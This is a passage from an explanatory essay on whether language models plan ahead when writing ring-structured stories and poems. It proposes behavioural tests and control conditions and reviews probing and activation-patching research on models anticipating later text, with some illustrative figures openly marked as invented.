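A model might also match the parts of a ring by their meaning without noticing their order. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) addresses a similar problem in single sentences. Its title is an example of the mirrored grammar it studies, in which the first noun goes with the last verb (the dog stumped) and the second noun goes with the first verb (the cat chased). Its benchmark has 9,720 questions about 360 such sentences. It pairs plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as one in which a waiter delivers the mail, so that a model can't rely on knowing what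 waiters usually do. Benzon's trial had no such safeguard, so ChatGPT could have matched a poisoned town with a healing spring because one is a remedy for the other.

Models struggled with order in *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of classical Chinese poetry that uses recent poems to reduce the chance that a model has memorised them. One task is to put the shuffled lines of a regulated verse back in order. Rhyme shows which lines belong in the even positions, parallel grammar identifies the middle couplets, and meaning distinguishes the opening from the close.

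Zhang and colleagues asked models to restore the correct order of eight lines. Eight lines have 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess would almost never be right. With ordinary prompts, models succeeded between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. With expert guidance in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro reached 36 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for human experts. The task is closer to recognising a ring than to writing one, because the model is given every line at the start, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a test of global planning.

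## Setting tasks in which the first half must anticipate the second

A model can develop an earlier detail, keep a commitment or recognise a ring by responding to text that already exists. Testing anticipation requires tasks that the model will usually fail if it writes the first half without regard to the second. The four tasks and the controls below are a proposal, although researchers have already used most of the components separately. The tests are behavioural, so they use the model's text and the probabilities it assigns to text, but not its activations.

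### A closing scene given in advance

In the simplest task, the prompt gives the model the story's final scene. It might describe an old woman ringing a cracked bell to call the fishing boats home, and ask for a five-part ring that ends with that scene. The model then has to write an opening that the final scene mirrors, perhaps one in which a girl cracks the bell and the boats fail to return.

Programs have written towards fixed endings for some time. Wang, Durrett and Erk (2020), in *Narrative Interpolation for Generating and Understanding Stories*, used a model based on GPT-2 to write the text between an earlier sentence and a later one. Given that Jim goes hiking and ends up needing rescue, for example, the program would supply the steps between. *Returning to the Start* (2024) describes a system that takes an opening sentence, writes a closing sentence related to it, and then fills in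 the middle. Stating the goal may not be enough for a weak model. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), a conventionally trained baseline could not reach the specified goals effectively, even with examples in its prompt.

When the prompt supplies the ending, the task tests whether a model can plan backward from it, separately from whether the model would have thought of it unaided. The investigator should draw the closing scenes at random from a list so that the model can't pick an ending that suits the opening it would have written anyway.

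### A poem that must also work backwards

A reverso is a poem whose second half repeats the lines of the first in reverse order, changing only punctuation and capital letters, and has to say something completely different. Its first half therefore fixes far more of what follows than the first line of a couplet, which fixes only the sound of one later word. The children's poet Marilyn Singer, who invented the form, describes it in *Reverso Poetry*. Her first one began "A cat / without / a chair: / Incomplete." Reversed, it reads "Incomplete: / A chair / without / a cat."

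Her reverso about Cinderella has nine lines in each half. In the first half, Cinderella expects to spend the evening working ("I'll be shining / these shoes") while others dance. In the second, she is the one dancing ("I'll be shining / at the ball"). The line "I'll be shining" has to make sense before both phrases, and the verb changes meaning between them.

A model can produce the form by copying its sentences in reverse, as Llama 3.1 405B did to make a palindrome. A program could even do the reversing, so that the model wrote only the first half. The only difficulty is choosing the lines, which the model has to do before the second half exists.

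Some poems reverse easily because their lines make sense in any order. A list of animals, for example, would say the same thing in both directions. To detect such poems, readers could compare the reversed half with several random shuffles of the same lines, without knowing which is which. If the shuffles read just as well, the model didn't choose its lines specifically for reversal. The investigator should also assign the subject, since some are much harder than others. In The Horn Book's *Five questions for Marilyn Singer*, Singer says that she could not make a reverso of "The Fisherman and His Wife".

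A reverso may need less foresight than it seems to. The same lines are neighbours in both halves, so a writer can work one line at a time, checking whether each new line could also come just before the previous one. This makes each join work in both directions, but it doesn't ensure that the reversed poem as a whole has a different meaning, so readers should give most weight to the change of meaning. Singer recommends moving lines around on a computer until they make sense. A model writing in a single pass can't do this, so her method doesn't show how far ahead a reverso has to be planned.

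### An object planted before anyone needs it

The prompt for the third task lists three mishaps for the first half of the story: a mill wheel jams, a child loses her voice, and a chapel door locks with the priest inside. The second half must undo them in reverse order. Each remedy must use an object that the story mentioned before the mishap, and no new objects may appear after the pivot. For example, a hatpin mentioned in the opening lines could later open the chapel door.

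A model that relies on look-back can search the first half for anything useful, such as the princess's girdle in the legend of St George, and will often find something if the first half is full of objects. For comparison, the investigator also needs first halves that the model wrote from the same list of mishaps but without the rule about remedies. Readers can judge how often these contain a usable remedy by chance. Only a higher rate under the rule would suggest that the model planted objects on purpose.

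The criteria Yun and colleagues used to filter their examples of foreshadowing are a useful starting point for scoring. The setup had to be concrete and unresolved when it appeared, the payoff had to resolve it with something new, and the two had to be some distance apart. The setup also had to look like deliberate foreshadowing only in hindsight. This last criterion is risky here, because a rater who knows about the locked door can easily decide that the hatpin was deliberate. It would be safer to show readers only the first half, ask which objects seem to have no purpose yet, and then check whether the second half uses them.

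### A turn at the exact middle

The last task fixes the length. The model must write an 800-word ring that turns between the 390th and 410th words, and mark the turn with a row of asterisks. A program can check this by counting, much as Vasileva checked her instructions. The task isolates timing, because the model has to fit everything the second half will answer into the first 400 or so words.

This task is the weakest of the four because a model can pass it by counting to 400 and then turning. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found similar counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model breaks text into lines of fixed width, it keeps a running count of characters and estimates the distance to the end of the line. An investigator could mistake such a count for a plan, since both predict when the turn will come.

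A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may simply have miscounted. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *LARFT* that language models persistently struggle to hit a precise length. They trained four small models both to meet length targets and to count the words in their own output, which raised scores on length benchmarks by an average of 20.92 points.

An investigator could separate counting from planning by making counting easy. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write countdown markers in its output, so that the count is always visible in the text. The investigator could then ask for the same five-part ring in 400, 800 and 1,600 words. A model that allotted space in advance would write shorter parts from the start of the 400-word version, whereas one that only tracked the count might start at its usual pace and cram in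 the last part before the turn. Well-paced parts would be evidence only of a plan for the form, because a model can divide 200 words among the parts of the first half without any idea of what happens in them.

### Telling the model late

Each task also needs a comparison showing what the model can do without advance notice. In the late-instruction control, the model receives the instruction to write the story as a ring at the start of one group of runs. In the other group, it receives the rest of the brief, writes the first half, and gets the ring instruction only at the pivot. The model may not change what it has already written in either group.

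Suppose, with invented figures, that blind readers accept 61 per cent of the early group's stories as rings and 48 per cent of the late group's. The late group didn't know in advance that it would have to write a ring, so its 48 per cent suggests that look-back is enough to produce one nearly half the time. Anticipating the ring accounts for at most the 13-point difference between the groups. Measuring that difference requires large groups. With 100 independent runs in each, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −1 to 27 points, and with 400 in each, from about 6 to 20.

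The same control would be particularly informative for a reverso. A model in the late group would learn that its lines had to work backwards only after writing them, so all it could do is reverse them. The group's success rate would show how often lines chosen for another purpose happen to be reversible.

In the closest precedent, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 160 story briefs, delivering each brief both all at once and over five to nine turns. This produced 960 matched pairs of stories. The average structure score fell from 3.231 to 2.755 on a five-point scale when the brief came in stages. The models also missed more of the requirements, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Among 180 pairs in which both stories met the same share of requirements, those written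 from the full brief still scored 0.239 points higher for structure.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model which learns of a requirement late may patch it into the story when a new overall plan would be better, though they acknowledge that their comparison can't establish this. Their models could revise earlier text, and only the final version counted. If a test of anticipation allowed this, a model could go back and plant the hatpin after learning about the door.

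Late instructions also lower scores when there is nothing to foreshadow. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and school arithmetic, into pieces that arrived over several turns. The scores of 15 models fell by an average of 39 per cent, and a smaller experiment with two models found that two turns were enough to cause problems. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Some of the 13 points could therefore come from the interruption, so they are only an upper limit.

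The investigator can reduce this problem by stopping both groups at the pivot and giving them the same message stating the full ring requirement, which will be new only to the late group. This may not remove the difference completely. When Laban and colleagues repeated all the pieces of the instruction in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when given the full instruction at the start.

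Another check is to give a late instruction that no first half could prepare for, such as a switch to the present tense. If the model scored 5 points lower when it learned of this switch late (also an invented figure), subtracting those 5 points from the 13 would give a rough estimate of 8 points due to anticipation.

A cleaner method is to take the first halves out of their original conversations. Fresh runs of the model receive a first half from either group and the same prompt asking for a second half that completes the ring, so only the words of the first half can make a difference. If the early group's first halves still lead to more successful rings, they must be easier to complete. But they could be easier because they have clear parts and obvious loose ends, in which case the model planned the form without planning any particular ending.

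### The probability of the assigned ending

*What's the plan?* finds that a model can often regenerate a line's rhyme from the rest of the line, even when the line before it is removed. An investigator can adapt this test to check whether the first half of a story anticipates a particular ending. The model first writes the story with an instruction to reach that ending. The investigator then removes the instruction, has the model continue from the first half alone, and checks whether the new continuation moves towards the same ending.

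1. Assign a closing scene at random and have the model write a ring that ends with it.
2. Keep the first half, and delete the prompt and the second half.
3. Add a neutral link, such as "This is how the story ended:", and have the model compute the probability of the main sentence of the assigned scene.
4. Repeat step 3 with first halves that the model wrote for other scenes.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The product is usually tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table gives invented results for two closing scenes, one with the cracked bell and one in which a man burns a letter without reading it.

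| First half written for | Log-probability of the bell sentence | Log-probability of the letter sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the bell scene | −41 | −39 |
| the letter scene | −46 | −33 |

The bell sentence scores −41 after the first half written for it and −46 after the other first half. This difference of 5 nats means the sentence is about 148 times (e⁵) as likely after the right first half. The effect is modest when spread over the whole sentence. If the sentence has 20 tokens, each becomes about 28 per cent more probable on average.

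The useful comparison is down each column, where the sentence stays the same and the first half changes. Across the top row, the letter sentence is more probable than the bell sentence even after the bell story's first half, but that may only be because the letter sentence is shorter or more commonplace. Comparing down a column removes this problem and also reveals when a first half is too bland. An opening about a village that has fallen on hard times suits almost any ending, so it wouldn't make its assigned ending much more probable than other first halves do. A real study would average over many scenes and many first halves for each.

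A high score may also come from leaked words. A model that has read about a bell in its prompt is likely to mention bells in its opening, and a later sentence about a bell then becomes more probable whether or not the story prepares for it. There are several ways to check:

- Score a paraphrase of the ending that shares no important words with the first half.
- Shuffle the sentences of the first half. If the ending stays just as probable, the vocabulary is probably doing most of the work.
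- Take a first half written for another scene, add the leaked words in sentences that don't affect the plot, and score the ending again.

Banning the leaked words altogether would be too strict, since a story may need to mention the bell to crack it. An opening that announces the ending, such as by saying that an old woman will one day ring the bell, is a separate problem. It would score very well, so readers should flag it.

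The opposite problem is a well-prepared ending that nobody expects. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) studies detective stories, which should surprise the reader and still make sense afterwards. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the clues to the killer are in the narrator's own account, but readers tend to trust him and overlook them. An ending hidden this well might do badly on the regeneration test. Readers can also help here if they see the closing scene with two first halves and choose the one it belongs to, because they can then use preparation that is visible only in hindsight.

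Token probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, but the investigator can still estimate an ending's probability by sampling. Wagner and colleagues stopped 25-paragraph stories at several points, had the model continue each one 5 to 20 times, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. For a ring, the investigator would count the continuations that end with somebody ringing the bell. Wagner and colleagues warn that if a model's stories are all alike, the culprit will be predictable even without clues, which is another reason to compare the results with those from first halves written for other endings.

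### Mirrored, repeated and linear versions

A model might prepare well for an assigned ending for reasons unrelated to the ring structure. To test whether the structure matters, an investigator can have the model write three versions of a six-part story with the same setting and closing scene. One is a ring (A B C C' B' A'), one presents the matching parts in the same order as the originals (A B C A' B' C'), and one is a linear story with no required pairs.

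In the ring, the closing scene corresponds to A, so the cracked bell should appear at the very beginning. In repeated order it corresponds to C, so the preparation should come just before the second half begins. The investigator can run the regeneration test after each of the three parts to see when the ending becomes more probable. If the model prepares for the form it was given, the rise should come early in the ring and later in the repeated version. A model that only scatters hints about bells would probably produce a similar rise in both.

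The linear version shows how much the model prepares for a known ending when the prompt doesn't ask for a pattern. If the linear stories set up the bell scene as well as the ring stories do, the model can write towards an ending, but asking for a ring doesn't help it do so.

Comparing success rates between the two patterned versions takes more care. Mirrored order suits a writer who always deals with the latest unfinished matter first, so rings may be easier to complete by looking back. But this ring may also be harder, because A and A' are five parts apart, while every pair in the repeated version is three parts apart. Running the late-instruction control on both versions would help, because it compares early and late notice within each form.

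### Outlines, stored stories and raters

A model's reasoning can spoil any of these tests by serving as an outline. The investigator should turn reasoning off where possible and save everything the model writes. A title such as "The Cracked Bell" is also a small explicit plan, so the prompt should forbid titles and prologues. If a provider hides the reasoning and doesn't let users turn it off, a good first half from that model is not evidence of latent planning.

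Even if a model writes the halves in separate turns, an outline in its hidden reasoning can still shape the first half. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard chat interfaces discard hidden reasoning between turns. The outline would therefore disappear only after the model had written the first half.

Baldelli and colleagues had models host a game of hangman, which requires choosing a secret word and sticking to it. Partway through, they split the game into several branches. In one they asked for the word, and in the others they asked whether it was another word that fitted the clues. Standard chat models failed this test whatever their size. If two words fit the visible conversation and the model has no other information, it cannot determine which one it chose.

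The same argument limits what a latent plan can be. With reasoning off, two runs with the same prompt and the same text so far will have essentially the same activations, so a model may lean strongly towards one ending but can't have privately picked one of several at random. An investigator could split a story at the pivot in the same way and ask the model in each branch how it will end. If the answers agree, the model leans strongly towards that ending, though the text may have made it obvious to any reader.

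Memorised stories are easier to exclude. Drawing the setting, mishaps and closing scene at random makes it unlikely that a story in the training data fits them all. The investigator should also check the output for long passages copied from published stories, and avoid reverso prompts on subjects that Singer has used.

Finally, raters who know that a story comes from the early group may look harder for its mirrored pairs. Singh and colleagues hid the condition and showed the two stories in random order, and Jung and colleagues withheld condition labels from the model that annotated stories in one of their experiments. Raters may still infer the condition from the text, for instance if a story ends with a remark that everything has come full circle. Investigators can check this by asking separate readers to guess which group each story came from.

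Even blind raters often disagree. In the study by Singh and colleagues, agreement on structure among three raters was only 0.201, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average ratings still favoured the full brief in 35 of 50 pairs, with five ties, so comparisons between conditions can be useful even when individual scores are unreliable. The wording of the question also matters. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) asks whether an ending feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt". That is a good question about quality, but a model can write an earned ending by looking back at the earlier text, so raters should also say which earlier passage earned it.

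## Reading the coming text from a model's activations

A first half that prepares well for its ending is only indirect evidence of a plan. If the model represented the ending in advance, its activations should contain some trace of the ending before the model writes it, and a probe can be used to detect that trace. Probes can often recover the subject of the next paragraph, and sometimes a detail from the next sentence. They recover much less about later text, and it is often unclear whether they recover more than a careful reader could guess from the text so far.

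### How a probe works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model that has just finished part A of a ring already represents A'. She has the model write several thousand stories and saves the activation at the last token of part A in each. She labels each story by how it ends, for example with a cure, a reunion or a funeral. She then trains a probe to take the activation and give a probability for each label. Training adjusts the probe to make the correct labels more probable, but doesn't change the model that wrote the stories. Finally, she tests the probe on stories she held back.

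The simplest probe is linear. For each label, it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Other probes have an extra layer and can find more complicated patterns. Either kind may make an inference that the model has not made. If the activation represents only a poisoned town, the probe can learn from its training stories that poisonings tend to lead to cures, and the investigator may wrongly attribute that inference to the model.

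A successful probe shows that the activation contains information that predicts the ending, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes decoded information that the model didn't use. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be at another token or layer, or in a form that the probe can't read.

### Early evidence

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how well the next few tokens can be predicted from a single activation. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model continues with "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" to the end of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would produce the same words there. A prompt of ten artificial tokens, tuned by a program for this purpose, worked best. With it, the model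 produced the right token two places ahead about 48 per cent of the time. A bigram model, which relies on counts of adjacent tokens, was right 20.1 per cent of the time.

This comparison may overstate how informative the activation is. The second run also received the tokens in between, so the model could predict "York" after seeing "New". Linear probes, which received only the activation, did much worse than the tuned prompt but still better than the bigram model. The bigram model is a weak baseline because it ignores nearly all of the preceding text, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tried stronger baselines.

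*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two reasons why an activation might contain information about later tokens, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes information for use with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes information for the next token that also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model might represent the poison in order to finish a sentence about the dragon, and the same information might later help it write about the cure.

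Wu and colleagues used a modified training method to separate pre-caching, where a model computes information specifically for later tokens, from the reuse of information it computed to predict the next token. When a model mispredicts a late token, ordinary training adjusts the computation at that token and the earlier computations that fed into it through attention, so the model can learn to pre-cache. Their "myopic" training blocks the adjustment to earlier computations, so the model learns to compute only what helps with the next token. If a myopic model performs worse than an ordinary one, the difference shows how much pre-caching helps.

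On an artificial task that required preparation, the myopic models did only slightly better than a program that always answered zero, while the ordinary models made almost no errors. On English text, the difference was small. An ordinary GPT-2 model had a prediction loss of 3.28 (lower is better) and a myopic one 3.40. A version with no access to information from earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training removed only about 6 per cent of the benefit of having earlier text. The difference grew with size among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so these experiments can't show whether anything carries over from one paragraph of a story to another.

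A model could plan a ring through breadcrumbs as well as pre-caching. If representing the healing spring helps the model predict "poison" rather than "fire" as the next token, even a myopic model could learn to form that representation. Finding little pre-caching therefore wouldn't rule out latent planning.

### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a whole paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break before it. They count a model as planning at the scale of a paragraph if a decoder can recover information about the paragraph before the model writes it. This is a looser standard than Hanna and Ameisen's, which also requires the representation to cause what follows.

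The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and two decoders. The continuation decoder needs no training. It gives a second copy of the model only a start marker and a paragraph break, replaces the activations at the break with those from the original text, and has the copy write up to 128 tokens. The autoencoder decoder is a linear probe that predicts the 1,024 numbers that another system, SONAR, would use to encode the coming paragraph. SONAR then turns those numbers into text.

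The table gives the average similarity between each kind of output and the paragraph that the model originally wrote, measured by comparing their embeddings.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity to the original |
| --- | --- |
| The model with no context | 0.20 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 |
| The model with only the first five tokens of the original | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 |
| The model with all the preceding text | 0.82 |

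For example, when the original paragraph was about migraine triggers, the autoencoder decoder produced a repetitive paragraph about managing migraines, and the continuation decoder produced a fluent one about sleep. When the original was about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the autoencoder decoder described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the continuation decoder described a conference but left the year, place and subject blank.

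Ratings by a language model showed a similar pattern. They placed 76 per cent of the autoencoder decoder's paragraphs in at least a related field, compared with 43 per cent of the continuation decoder's. But only 3 per cent of the autoencoder decoder's paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15 per cent of the continuation decoder's. The figure was 79 per cent for the model whose activations were decoded, when it had all the preceding text.

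Pochinkov and colleagues describe the information as equivalent to five or more tokens of future text. This measures the amount of information, not how far ahead the model looks. The migraine paragraph begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is", which is enough for a model to write on the right subject. The decoders recover about as much information as an opening like this reveals, but it could concern any part of the paragraph. In a ring, that much information about A' might distinguish a cure from a funeral, but probably not a healing spring from a herbal remedy.

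The results for whole responses were much weaker. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a similar decoder to recover an outline of the response from activations at the end of the prompt. About 54 per cent of the decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately, and 24 per cent shared at least minimal details. In one case, the outline was about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, but the decoder produced one about small dinosaurs. Even the matches in subject are weak evidence of planning, because the prompts already specified a title and a list of topics.

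In the experiment most relevant to rings, Pochinkov and colleagues applied the continuation decoder to individual tokens around the break between two paragraphs, using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics. The decoder output's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to have taken up the next topic mainly when it reached the break.

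Pochinkov and colleagues also tested misplaced paragraph breaks. When the break came five tokens early, the similarity at that point was 0.45. A break can therefore sometimes bring up the next topic before the model would normally reach it, but they found that it doesn't do so reliably. Perhaps the model could have retrieved the topic through attention all along, so it didn't need to represent it at every token. The decoder reads one token at a time, so it would miss a plan stored at an earlier token, such as the last token of the prompt.

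### Decoding a choice from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes to predict six properties of a response from the model's activations on the prompt, before the model had written any of the response. These properties included the response's length and, for stories, which animal would appear. In the animal task, the prompt gave the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer. They used 60 per cent of the examples to train the probes, 20 per cent to choose the model layer and the probe size, and the rest for testing.

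In instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, the predicted lengths followed the real ones closely. The probes also identified the correct animal from four possibilities well above chance, even when the training and test stories came from different collections. The models' own estimates of their response lengths were much less accurate, so the activations evidently contained information that the models could not easily report.

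These results look stronger than the decoded outlines, partly because the targets are easier. Choosing among four animals takes far less information than reconstructing an outline. Dong and colleagues also compared their animal probes with random guessing, not with predictions from the prompt's words. Those words can reveal a good deal about the coming text. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to introduce a frog than a parrot, and a question about why oceans matter will usually get a longer answer than one about the capital of France.

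Dong and colleagues then applied the probes at several points in the response, stopping before the word for the animal. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the models begin with a general plan, attend to local details, and then return to a clearer plan. But the late rise could reflect the accumulating text, since a parrot becomes more likely once the text has described the animal as "chatty". A probe for the last part of a ring would probably also become more accurate as that part approached, whether or not the model had a plan.

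Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and also tested whether the decoded information affected the story. Their probes did about as well on Llama 3 8B as the original ones, but less well on several Qwen-3 models. They then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in the story in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The sentences also did not seem worded to lead up to a particular animal. In one, a "small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but the same description would fit many other animals.

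This is good evidence that a probe can predict a choice without identifying its cause. It is weaker evidence that the models had no plan, because the replacement affected only the last token of the prompt, and the model could still attend to the original first sentence. Hanna and Ameisen accept that a strong effect might require changing several representations. The replacement also worked better on Llama 3 8B, the only model they tested that Dong and colleagues had also used.

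### When the task needs a longer view

How far ahead the information extends seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed their activations into a limited set of codes. They then calculated how much knowing the codes for the prompt reduces uncertainty about the codes for later tokens, a quantity called mutual information. They preferred this to probing because a trained probe can add information that isn't in the activations.

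In a task based on an invented grammar, the codes for the prompt carried about a fifth as much information about a token ten places further on as about the first new token. In a path-finding task, the information did not fade this way. On short paths, the codes carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to working backwards from the goal. A ring with an assigned closing scene also has a known goal, so it may resemble path-finding more than an ordinary story does. However, the path-finding prompt listed all the connections between points and so determined which paths were correct. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

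Each of their problems had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct path, its activations for the prompt carried more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. A model writing a ring might similarly represent several suitable endings at once, such as a healing spring and a visiting doctor. A probe that had to name the one ending the model eventually wrote would get a middling score, even though the model had represented that ending in advance.

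Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied written reasoning on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they trained on the tasks. In the smaller model, for each of the next two tokens, their probe's top five guesses included the right one more than half the time. Further ahead, the probe did well only on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, particularly on those regular tasks.

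In the parity task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. It goes through the digits one by one in similar wording, which makes the coming tokens easy to predict. But the probe could not predict the answer until almost the end. Its score for the right answer was 0.51, about chance, after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last.

A ring is also a regular pattern, but mainly in the order of its topics. After the pivot, a probe can predict that the story will return to B and then to A, much as it can predict that a count will move on to the next digit. The pattern doesn't supply the content of those parts, so predicting it is more like predicting the answer to Parity. The ring's regularity also spans whole paragraphs, while Xu and colleagues looked only eight tokens ahead.

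The prompt can also give a probe a shortcut. Xu and colleagues found that early activations predicted the length of the reasoning well for Parity, where a longer input sequence needs a longer count, but not for Cycle, where the length depends on the path between two points. A probe might likewise predict when a ring will turn only because the prompt specified five parts and 800 words.

On some easier tasks, such as common-sense questions, the probe could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations contained a rough indication of the answer rather than a worked-out plan. A model's activations might contain a similarly rough indication that a story about a poisoned town will end well.

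### The text-only baseline

A model computes its activations from the text so far, so they can't contain more information about the ending than the text does. In information theory, this is a case of the data-processing inequality:

I(activations; ending) ≤ I(text; ending)

Here I stands for mutual information. A reader with unlimited time and a copy of the model could therefore always predict the ending at least as well as a probe. A text-only baseline measures how well a capable but limited reader can predict the ending without the activations. If a probe does better, it is using information that the baseline did not extract from the text.

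The *Parascopes* results show why the comparison matters. Both decoders easily outperformed a copy of the model that had none of the preceding paragraphs. But when the model had all the preceding text, its new paragraph was much closer to the original than anything the decoders produced. This isn't strictly a text-only baseline, because a model that processes its own story again recomputes its activations, including any plan. A separate model would be a fairer baseline. Compared with baselines of this kind, Jung and colleagues' probes had a clear advantage only for the very next event in a story.

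The investigator should train a strong baseline on the same stories as the probe. Otherwise the probe could outperform the baseline just by learning the writer's habits, such as a tendency to end stories with someone looking out to sea. It would also help to give the stories to a second model of similar ability and train the same kind of probe on its activations. The second model didn't write the stories, so its activations can show how much a good reader would anticipate.

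A more direct test is to add the activation to the baseline's input and see how much the prediction improves:

gain = average of [log p(ending | text, activation) − log p(ending | text)]

Here p is the probability the predictor assigns to the real ending. A gain close to zero means this predictor got no useful information from the activation beyond what it found in the text. The model might still have had a plan, since it can plan an obvious ending, but this method couldn't detect that plan. A clear gain on new stories would be evidence that the activation contains information about the coming ending, but would not show that the activation causes the ending.

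### What a probe for A' would have to beat

An investigator could use these comparisons at each boundary in a five-part ring. Suppose A' has ten equally common kinds of ending, so guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. All the percentages in the table are invented.

| Where the probe reads | Text-only baseline correct | Probe correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the prompt | 14% | 15% |
| End of A | 31% | 42% |
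| End of B | 33% | 43% |
| End of C | 47% | 52% |
| End of B' | 74% | 76% |

The probe beats guessing by the widest margin at the end of B', but the baseline does almost as well there because most of the story is already written. The probe's 11-point advantage over the baseline at the end of A would be much better evidence if it held up in a large sample and against other strong baselines.

Different information is available at each boundary. At the end of the prompt, the setting may suggest some endings, and if the prompt assigns a closing scene, the probe can read the assignment. After A, the town's problem is known, and a poisoning suggests a cure. B adds another problem the story must resolve, and by the end of C a reader may have seen who can help. After B', only the last part remains to be predicted.

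A probe that reads the activation at the end of C may still be picking up part A. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, shuffled the earlier parts of long texts and measured how much the activations at the end changed. Most models depended heavily on nearby text, but distant text could also have an effect. To check whether a probe for A' is only detecting A, the investigator could compare stories with the same kind of opening. For example, if the stories all begin with a poisoned town, she could test whether the probe predicts which will end with a spring and which with a doctor.

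Random sampling also limits how accurately a probe can predict the coming text. Two stories with the same prompt and the same part A produce essentially the same activation, but later random draws may lead one to a spring and the other to a doctor. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always choosing the most probable token. For sampled text, they suggest training the probe to predict how often each result occurs.

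An investigator could therefore have the model continue each part A twenty times and count the endings. If twelve continuations ended with a spring and eight with a doctor, the best possible probe would assign those endings probabilities of about 60 and 40 per cent. It would predict the right ending only about 60 per cent of the time, so a score of 42 per cent might be closer to the maximum than it looks.

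## Changing a planned ending inside the model

A probe may detect information that a model never uses, so researchers who suspect a plan have to change the activation and see whether the ending changes. If the words before the new ending also change to fit it, the model was planning backward as well as forward. They have mostly tried this with rhyming couplets, because the first line determines how the last word should sound and a program can check the rhyme in a pronouncing dictionary.

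### Patching, steering and features

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with an activation from another. *Where's the Plan?*, by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, uses pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word. For example, one line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which might lead to a second line ending in "night", and the other ends in "fear" instead. Ma and Rui run the model on both lines and save its activations for the "fear" line. They then run the model on the "fright" line again, but substitute the saved activation at one token and one layer. In one such run, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". "Appear" rhymes with "fear", which wasn't in the text of that run, so the replaced activation must have affected the rhyme.

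Steering adds a vector to an activation and leaves the rest of it in place. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, an investigator can collect many first lines with each rhyme and compare their average activations at the same position:

steering vector = *m* × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

The lines in each group cover different subjects, which largely average out, so the vector mostly represents the difference in sound. The number *m* sets the strength, and *What's the plan?* uses 1.5.

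Patching and steering with averages can show that an activation affects the rhyme, but not whether it represents a sound, a particular word or something else. Researchers use transcoders to try to distinguish these possibilities. A transcoder is a small model that learns to imitate the part of each layer that updates every token's list separately, using a large number of features, nearly all of which are zero at any given token. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the sound "-ight". Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and they can then switch it off or turn it up and see what the language model writes.

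A feature circuit is a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output. For the sentence about someone who handles financial records, Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in Qwen-3 14B in which features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an", and these make "an" the next word. The diagram takes the model's attention as given, so it can show what information came from an earlier word but not why the model attended to that word. This limits its usefulness for studying look-back.

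### Rabbit and habit

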